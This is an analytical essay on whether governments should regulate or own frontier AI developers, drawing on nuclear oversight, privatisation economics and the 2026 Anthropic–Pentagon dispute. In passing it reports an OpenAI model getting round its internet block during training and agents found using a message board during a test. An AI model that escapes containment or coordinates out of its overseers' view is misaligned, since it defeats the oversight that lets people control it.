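| Arrangement | Who runs the sites | Who checks safety | Can the checker stop work? | What outsiders can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
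| US power reactors until 1975 | Mostly private utilities | The Atomic Energy Commission, which also promoted reactors | Yes | Licensing papers, but the commission held back awkward test results |
| US power reactors since 1975 | Mostly private utilities | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Yes | Most inspection reports and decisions |
| US weapons sites | Contractors for the Energy Department | The department, with an outside safety board | The department can, the board cannot | The board's recommendations and the secretary's replies |
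| French power reactors | EDF, owned by the state | A separate authority | Yes | Decisions and letters that follow inspections |

A regulator needs funding that the organizations it regulates cannot control. The Atomic Energy Commission could divert money from safety tests to breeder reactors because it controlled both budgets. Today the Nuclear Regulatory Commission collects most of its budget in fees from the companies it regulates, although Congress still sets the total. An AI agency with a budget of $500 million could charge five developers $100 million each. If the state owned one of them, the law would have to require it to pay like the others, or a minister could put pressure on the agency by withholding the fee.

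A regulator who wants another term has a reason to please whoever grants it. The French rule of one long term removes that reason, though the president still chooses most of the commissioners. American regulators have become less protected. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, four years before his term ended. A regulator who can lose the job for one unwelcome decision would find it hard to hold back a model the president wanted.

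Unlike the American safety board, the French authority can stop work. The board could publicly recommend that the Energy Department close a building, but the department could reject the recommendation. In the running example, such a board would advise waiting three months, but the state-owned developer's manager could send a written reply and release the model the next day.

A regulator's other powers depend heavily on its power to publish. A minister who overrules a regulator in public has to defend the decision, and a regulator whose reports are public finds it harder to go easy on a colleague. In both the French merger and the American tests of 1971, the question was whether people outside the agency would learn that experts had doubts.

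### Would it survive a secret project?

A government that took over AI development for national security would probably classify much of it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's model weights are already valuable to spies, and a military project would also want to hide what its models could do. Secrecy need not affect how a regulator is funded or how long its members serve. Its inspectors can get security clearances, as the safety board's staff do, and its orders to stop work can be binding even if they are classified.

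Publication would suffer most. The law could require a secret agency to tell a few members of Congress about its doubts. But the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had clearances, a large staff and a legal right to be kept informed, and the commission still kept the cooling tests from it. Those tests involved no military secrets. The commission just did not want the trouble, and it could have hidden them more easily in a classified project.

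An agency could preserve a little openness by publishing the number of stop orders it issued each year without describing the models. It could also state publicly that a minister had overruled it and give the reasons to Congress in private. Reports could become public automatically after five years unless a judge extended the secrecy. A five-year-old report would do little to prevent an accident in a field that changes within months, but officials might be more careful if they knew it would be published.

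One could cite the US Navy as evidence that an owner can regulate itself safely. Its nuclear propulsion programme designs its reactors, oversees their operation and sets its own safety rules, mostly in secret. The Navy says it has had no reactor accidents since its first nuclear submarine went to sea in 1955. The programme's director normally serves for eight years, and so has to live with the consequences of early decisions. Sailors also sleep close to the reactors, which gives the Navy an immediate reason to keep them safe.

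The Navy's reactor programme shows that self-regulation can work in favourable conditions. The Navy has run similar kinds of reactor for decades and knows what a safe one looks like. Frontier AI developers do not know what a safe model looks like, and neither would a government that took them over. The people most exposed to a dangerous model would mostly be outside the project. I think the Energy Department's weapons sites are a closer comparison, because the work there was secret and rushed, and much of the harm fell on people living nearby.

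### Shareholder, customer and overseer

The US government does not own a frontier developer, but by late 2026 it was taking on several conflicting roles. It bought AI models for the armed forces and other departments. It had restricted access to Fable 5 on safety grounds and offered to examine new models before release. It was also discussing taking shares in the developers, following deals like the one with Intel.

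As a customer, the government wants capable models soon and with few limits on their use, as Anthropic found in its dispute with the Pentagon. As a shareholder, it wants the company's value to rise. As an overseer, it should sometimes take steps that delay the models and lower the company's value.

Suppose a licensing agency refuses to let OpenAI release a model, and the news takes 5% off the $1.4 trillion valuation it sought in the autumn. Shareholders lose $70 billion on paper. The Treasury loses nothing if the state owns no shares, $3.5 billion if it holds the 5% stake that Altman reportedly suggested, and $35 billion if it owns half the company. In the running example, holding back the doubtful model avoids $10 billion of expected harm. Once the state owns more than about 14%, its paper loss exceeds the harm avoided, and a finance minister who looked only at the public accounts would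 want the agency to allow the release.

The country would lose less than the $70 billion paper loss, since some of that value would move to rivals that gained OpenAI's customers. A fund that held half of every large developer, as Senator Sanders proposes, would recover part of it, which is an advantage over owning a stake in one company. But if the refusal made investors expect the agency to be strict with everyone, all the developers would lose value, and the fund would lose more than a shareholder in only one of them.

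A small stake without votes may be the worst position for safety. The government would have a reason to want a high share price but no say in how the company tests its models. An outright owner would have a much bigger conflict of interest but could at least order the tests. A government that wants a share of the profits could avoid most of the conflict by taxing them. A tax also gives the treasury an interest in high profits, but that interest is spread over the whole economy and does not depend on one company's decisions.

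If the state takes shares, the OECD's rule suggests putting them in a fund that has no contact with the licensing agency. The defence department should not have a vote in the agency's decisions either, although it could submit evidence that a delay would be dangerous. The agency would publish its decision and any objection from the fund or the military. If the heads of all three bodies report to the president, their separation depends on the president not interfering, which no formal structure can guarantee.

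The US government's golden share in US Steel shows how the roles of owner and regulator can merge. If the government held a similar veto over an AI developer's releases, officials could use it to demand safety tests, but also to demand a lower price for the army or the removal of a limit on military use. The company would struggle to tell why they had refused a release. A licence that an agency can refuse only on safety grounds, with written reasons and a right of appeal, would be harder to misuse.

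Favouritism would also be easier to notice in an industry with some private developers. Suppose the agency approved a state-owned developer's model after holding back a private competitor's model with the same test score. The competitor would have the motive and the evidence to complain, and it could sue, which one federal agency cannot normally do to another. If a single national project were the country's only frontier developer, there would be no competitor to object.

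## Can a government bind itself under either arrangement?

Separate budgets, long terms for regulators and published decisions protect the public only while the government leaves them in place. A president can dismiss a regulator, and a new majority in Congress can rewrite the law. Economists call this a commitment problem. A government would like to promise how it will behave later, but nobody can hold it to the promise. The comparison between regulation and ownership has so far mostly assumed that officials want safe AI but lack information or have conflicting duties. The comparison changes if officials may stop wanting safe AI.

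### The power to stop a run and the power to restart it

Schmidt cites the economist Oliver Williamson's argument that a state-owned firm should never do worse than a private one, because the government could let managers run it as a private owner would and step in only when that would improve matters. By this reasoning, a government that owned OpenAI would leave its research alone except to prevent accidents.

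The argument for state ownership fails if nobody can hold ministers to intervening only for safety. Sappington and Stiglitz thought that the main difference between a state firm and a private one was that the government could intervene more easily in the state firm, which can help or harm safety. When an OpenAI model in training got round its internet block in September 2026, a minister in charge of the company could have stopped the run as soon as the alarm sounded. The same minister could have restarted it that evening, before anyone had found the cause, because a rival was catching up. A licensing agency that had suspended the run would have had to issue a new decision to let it resume, and a court might have asked for its reasons.

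In the running example, holding back the doubtful model is worth $8 billion to society. The country gains that amount whenever ministers make careless managers wait, and loses it whenever they make careful managers release the model. Ownership helps only if ministers overrule careless managers more often than careful ones. OpenAI alone provided examples of both carelessness and care in 2026. Its staff let a test continue in June after finding the agents' message board, but in September the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without being ordered to.

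Ownership also weakens the government's threats against its own managers. In a 1990 version of Schmidt's model, the manager enjoys running a large operation and so loses out when the government orders less. In the earlier example about safety work, the government responds to high costs by cutting its order from 8 units to 6 if it owns the developer, and to 4 if it does not. The private firm's manager therefore tries harder to keep costs down. Economists say the state's manager has a soft budget constraint, meaning that the money keeps coming even when costs are too high.

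A government could fail to enforce safety deadlines in the same way. Suppose a minister announces that a state-owned developer will lose computing power if it falls behind on its tests. If it does fall behind, carrying out the threat would delay a model that other ministers want. The minister would probably relent, and the managers can foresee this. An agency that has no use for the model has less reason to relent.

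### Why it can help if officials know less

Shapiro and Willig (1990), in *Economic Rationales for the Scope of Privatization*, considered officials who pursue personal aims. In Schmidt's summary of their argument, a parliament or government designs the system, and a separate official then either runs the state firm or regulates the private one. The official learns less about a private firm than about a state firm. This lets the private firm keep an information rent at the public's expense, but it also makes it harder for the official to use the firm for personal aims.

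An example with invented figures shows how this could work. Suppose an official would gain favours and career prospects worth $60 million if a developer dropped a safeguard that annoys a powerful ally. Dropping it would cost the developer between zero and $100 million in lost customers and staff, with every figure equally likely, and only the company's managers know the exact cost. Suppose too that the official values public money as much as private gain. If the state owns the developer, the official can find out the cost and orders the change whenever it is below $60 million, which is 60% of the time. If the developer is private, the official has to buy the change without knowing the cost. The official's best offer is $30 million, which the developer accepts 30% of the time.

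The same ignorance among officials can also block useful requests. In the earlier example about adapting a model to a new danger, a government that did not own the developer got a change worth $100 million only half the time. So whether it is better for officials to know less depends on how often they ask for the wrong thing.

Laffont (1994), in *Comment on "Public Versus Regulated Private Enterprise," by Willig*, replied that good democratic institutions already put strong limits on officials' private aims. He considered privatisation "more a matter of political science than of economics". If a parliament could write complete instructions for its officials, he thought, public ownership would be better. He also doubted that a government knows more about companies it owns. After France nationalised several companies, its finance ministry claimed to know less about them than before. Previously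 the companies had to give the ministry information to justify their subsidies, but after nationalisation their directors could go straight to the president.

The example also assumes that the official can only offer money, but officials can usually make threats as well. If this official could cost the developer $70 million by cancelling contracts, the developer would give in whenever dropping the safeguard cost less than that. This would happen 70% of the time, more often than under state ownership, because the official would no longer have to count the developer's losses. The Cairo Review describes how Beijing can steer private AI companies through security reviews, model registration and access to computing power, and so has less need to take them over. Private ownership limits officials only where something else, usually a court, limits their threats.

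### Harm by private parties and harm by the state

*The New Comparative Economics* (Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues, 2003) places courts, rules and state ownership on a single scale. It uses "disorder" for the harm that private parties do to one another through theft, fraud, monopoly or negligence, and "dictatorship" for the harm that the state and its agents do, including milder abuses such as a regulator keeping out a company's competitors. A state strong enough to control disorder can also abuse its power.

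Djankov and colleagues rank four ways of controlling business by how much power officials get. Under market discipline, officials have no power and companies behave well to protect their reputations. Private lawsuits give some power to judges. Regulation gives officials more power, and state ownership gives them complete control. Each step reduces private harm and raises the risk of abuse by the state. The best choice is the one that minimizes the sum of private harm and state abuse, and it differs between activities and countries. Diamond traders, who deal with one another repeatedly, need very little state supervision. They find state ownership plausible for prisons, the police and the armed forces, where they think private control would be too dangerous.

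New technology can change which choice is best. Djankov and colleagues argue that American courts dealt with commercial disputes well enough before the Civil War. Then railways and other large firms began injuring workers and passengers, and these firms could defeat complaints by hiring better lawyers or bribing judges. More regulation became worthwhile, although it also gave companies more reason to capture the regulators. Frontier AI may bring a similar change, since its victims often cannot trace the harm and developers could not pay for the worst of it.

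Djankov and colleagues gave no figures for the losses. The figures in the table are invented and are in billions of dollars a year. They favour ownership because they are based on the assumption that it prevents more private harm than a licence does.

| Instrument | Private harm that remains | Harm by a careful government | Harm by an abusive government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market discipline | 20 | 0 | 0 |
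| Lawsuits | 14 | 1 | 2 |
| Licence | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| State ownership | 1 | 4 | 25 |

If the government is careful, ownership has the lowest total, $5 billion compared with $8 billion for a licence. If the government is abusive, ownership has the highest, $26 billion, and a licence has the lowest, $15 billion. On these figures, a licence is better than ownership once the chance of an abusive government exceeds about 21%.

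AI does not perfectly fit the scale between private harm and state abuse, because giving the state more power could increase both. For example, an official who makes a developer drop a safeguard is abusing state power, and the change may also help criminals misuse the model.

### The Department of War and Anthropic

The dispute over military use of Claude shows how much pressure a government can put on a developer it does not own. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, and its Defense Department contract was worth up to $200 million. In early 2026 the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, negotiated to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to those uses except mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

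Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that in late February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened two actions if Anthropic did not give way. He might use the Defense Production Act to designate the company essential to national security, or he might label it a risk to the military's supply chain. A company can hardly be both indispensable and too dangerous to use, so he probably chose these threats to pressure Anthropic.

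Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal letters that followed relied on two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each of them in a separate court.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California called the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk "illegal and baseless". According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, she found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly defending its restrictions, which the First Amendment protects. An internal memorandum gave the company's contacts with the press as the reason for raising its risk level. Officials had also misunderstood the technology and had given Anthropic no chance to correct them. Lin did not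 think the company's products were a meaningful threat to national security, Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other law, by two votes to one. That law covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, while the law in Lin's case requires a risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority did not think the person needed a bad motive. The majority thought Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, who thought Congress meant to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries,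 not an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its products. Anthropic was considering its options when Stanciuc (2026) wrote *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

The department had a serious argument. Claude's restrictions had blocked tasks that government users requested, and the department and Anthropic had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation abroad. The majority thought it reasonable to worry that a defence system might not work as expected. Many people would also want elected officials, not a company, to decide how an army fights. But the department could have bought from another supplier. Hegseth instead tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor.

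Private ownership allowed Anthropic to refuse, complain in public and win in one court. If the state had owned Anthropic, a minister could have ordered the managers to retrain Claude and replaced any who objected. But private ownership gave only partial protection. Officials could use the appeals court's reading against other safety training that makes a model refuse their requests, and a company with less money might have given in at the February meeting. Congress could narrow the broader law by changing a few words, but it could just as easily widen the law in Lin's case, though it could not legislate away a First Amendment ruling.

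### The case against state control

In June 2026, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, argued against state control, including small stakes as well as full takeovers. In his view, officials with a stake would choose which firms and technical approaches to support, companies would work to please politicians instead of customers, and the United States would lose the competition that made it a technological leader. He points out that the Trump administration used its golden share in US Steel, a special stake, to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. This is not proof of abuse, because the share openly gave the government a veto over some closures. But an official with a veto over AI models would face similar pressure from any industry or region that stood to gain or lose.

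Thierer also fears for free speech. He quotes David Sacks, whom he calls Trump's AI czar, warning that nationalisation would "accelerate the corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward". Sacks worried about a "Central Government AI" with great power over information and people's behaviour. His warning carries some weight because he belonged to the administration that was discussing stakes, although he was also warning conservatives against regulation. The danger is real because the owner of a chatbot could change its answers about the government without passing a law or telling anyone.

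The argument about speech is weaker against government ownership of one developer than against a takeover of the whole industry, because people could switch to another developer's chatbot. Thierer also says little about the harm that private companies might do. He recommends broad taxes and generally applicable regulations, but doesn't explain how general rules would stop a company from releasing a model like the one in the running example.

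One of Thierer's examples counts against licences. He writes that Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, threatened to revoke broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and talk-show hosts' comments about Trump. Carr made the threat without owning the stations, relying on the commission's power to protect "the public interest", a standard that leaves a great deal to an official's opinion. An AI licence with such a vague standard would be just as easy to misuse. A hostile official would have much less room to misuse it if the agency could refuse a licence only because of a specific danger, such as help with making weapons.

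### Regulators who serve the industry

Critics of regulation warn that companies end up controlling their regulators. The economist Alfred Kahn wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance gradually comes to equate the public interest with the interests of the existing companies, because it depends on them to provide the service. In the late 1970s President Carter asked him to help reform the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares. Kahn concluded that the airlines had captured the board too thoroughly for reform to work, and he helped abolish it.

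The incentives in AI also favour capture. In the running example, waiting would cost the developer $2 billion, while the expected harm is about $30 for each person in the United States. The developer will therefore hire lobbyists, while hardly anyone will write to Congress over an expected loss of $30.

Companies influenced the rules of 2026. OpenAI proposed the contents of a national law, California fines developers for breaking safety plans they wrote themselves, and companies that signed the White House accord can ignore it without legal penalty. After Amazon's reported part in the Fable 5 case, The Cairo Review suggests that cloud companies may become regulators of a kind. None of this proves regulatory capture, since the companies also know the technology best. Djankov and colleagues mention a similar suspicion among historians, that large American firms wanted safety rules for factories,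 mines and meat-packing plants in the early twentieth century because smaller rivals would struggle to pay for compliance.

State ownership doesn't eliminate capture, and on Kahn's reasoning it may make capture worse, since an owner is even more responsible for a company's success than a commission is. The French directors who bypassed the finance ministry and appealed to higher authorities worked for state firms. A safety agency that doesn't set prices or have to keep a service running should be under less pressure than Kahn's board.

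Companies may also use shares to win favour. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) cites a CNBC report that OpenAI offered a 5% stake to ease political pressure in Washington. The stake was then worth about $42.6 billion. Techdirt's writer saw the plan as Trump demanding a cut in return for not attacking the companies. Altman had suggested a stake in early 2025, which makes extortion less likely, but both sides may still have expected something in return.

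### Would a government that refuses to regulate own any better?

Trump's stated reason for wanting stakes in AI companies was money. In June 2026 he spoke of "almost a partnership with the American public" and predicted the public would become very rich. By September he was still considering stakes and still opposed AI regulation. It seems to follow that a government unwilling to regulate developers would also own them badly, because the same officials would be in charge and have more power.

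This is probably right about motives. Ministers who will not make a private company lose $2 billion for safety have even less reason to do it when the treasury shares the loss. The Department of War wanted fewer restrictions on a model it did not own, and it would have been unlikely to add restrictions if it had owned the model.

A government that dislikes rules may still be willing to act. Trump rejected licensing in June, yet his officials restricted Fable 5 on safety grounds. The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives now believe officials expect early access to new models and constant consultation before major launches, whether or not any rule requires it. Standing rules bind officials as well as companies, and this administration may object to them mostly for that reason. If it owned the developers, it might well stop a model that frightened it, but nobody could predict when.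 Customers who dislike that uncertainty may turn to openly published models, particularly Chinese ones, over which Washington has less control.

A government may also want to regulate but lack the votes to pass a law. In the United States, ownership would seldom solve this problem, because a takeover would probably need an act of Congress too.

### When governments change

A newly elected government takes control of state-owned companies at once, while existing laws remain in force until they are repealed. Suppose one doubtful model like the one in the running example appears every year. A careful government blocks its release, and a careless one allows it, which costs society $8 billion each time. Each government lasts four years, and passing or repealing a law takes two. The table shows the losses over eight years, and its top row assumes the careful government's licence law is already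 in force at the start.

| Order of governments | State owns the developer throughout | Developer is private, careful government uses a licence law |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, then careless | $32bn | $16bn |
| Careless, then careful | $32bn | $48bn |

The case for ownership is therefore strongest when a careless government buys a developer for reasons other than safety and then loses an election. A careful successor can hold back dangerous models from its first day in office, without waiting two years for a law. A president who took office in 2029 could inherit whatever stakes Trump had bought and use them for safety, but only if the shares carried control. A stake like the one in Intel does not, so the successor would still need a new law. The careless government would also negotiate the terms of the purchase, and it could sell the shares before leaving office.

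A careless government might get round a licence law without repealing it if it appointed an agency head who approved every application. The loss in the top row would then rise to $32 billion, the same as under ownership. Djankov and colleagues describe a possible remedy, in which the government writes specific rules and private parties enforce them in court. If state governments or citizens' groups could sue an agency for approving a model without the required tests, enforcement would not depend entirely on the president. This would work only for duties that a court can check, such as running a test.

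An abusive government might also try to stay in power for good, and owning a frontier developer could help it do so. In the earlier table, ownership was better than a licence only if the chance of an abusive government was below about 21%. Suppose such a government has a 10% chance of winning each election and never leaves once it wins. After three elections, the chance that one is in power is 27%, which is above that threshold. Even a government with good intentions should allow for this risk before it buys a developer.

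American states give the public some protection from a careless president. California's attorney general can sue a developer for breaking the state's safety law even if the federal government neglects AI safety. If Congress replaced the state laws with a federal licensing law, a careful president would have much stronger powers than any state has now. But if a careless president stopped enforcing it, the states could no longer step in unless Congress had kept their laws in force or let them sue under the federal one.
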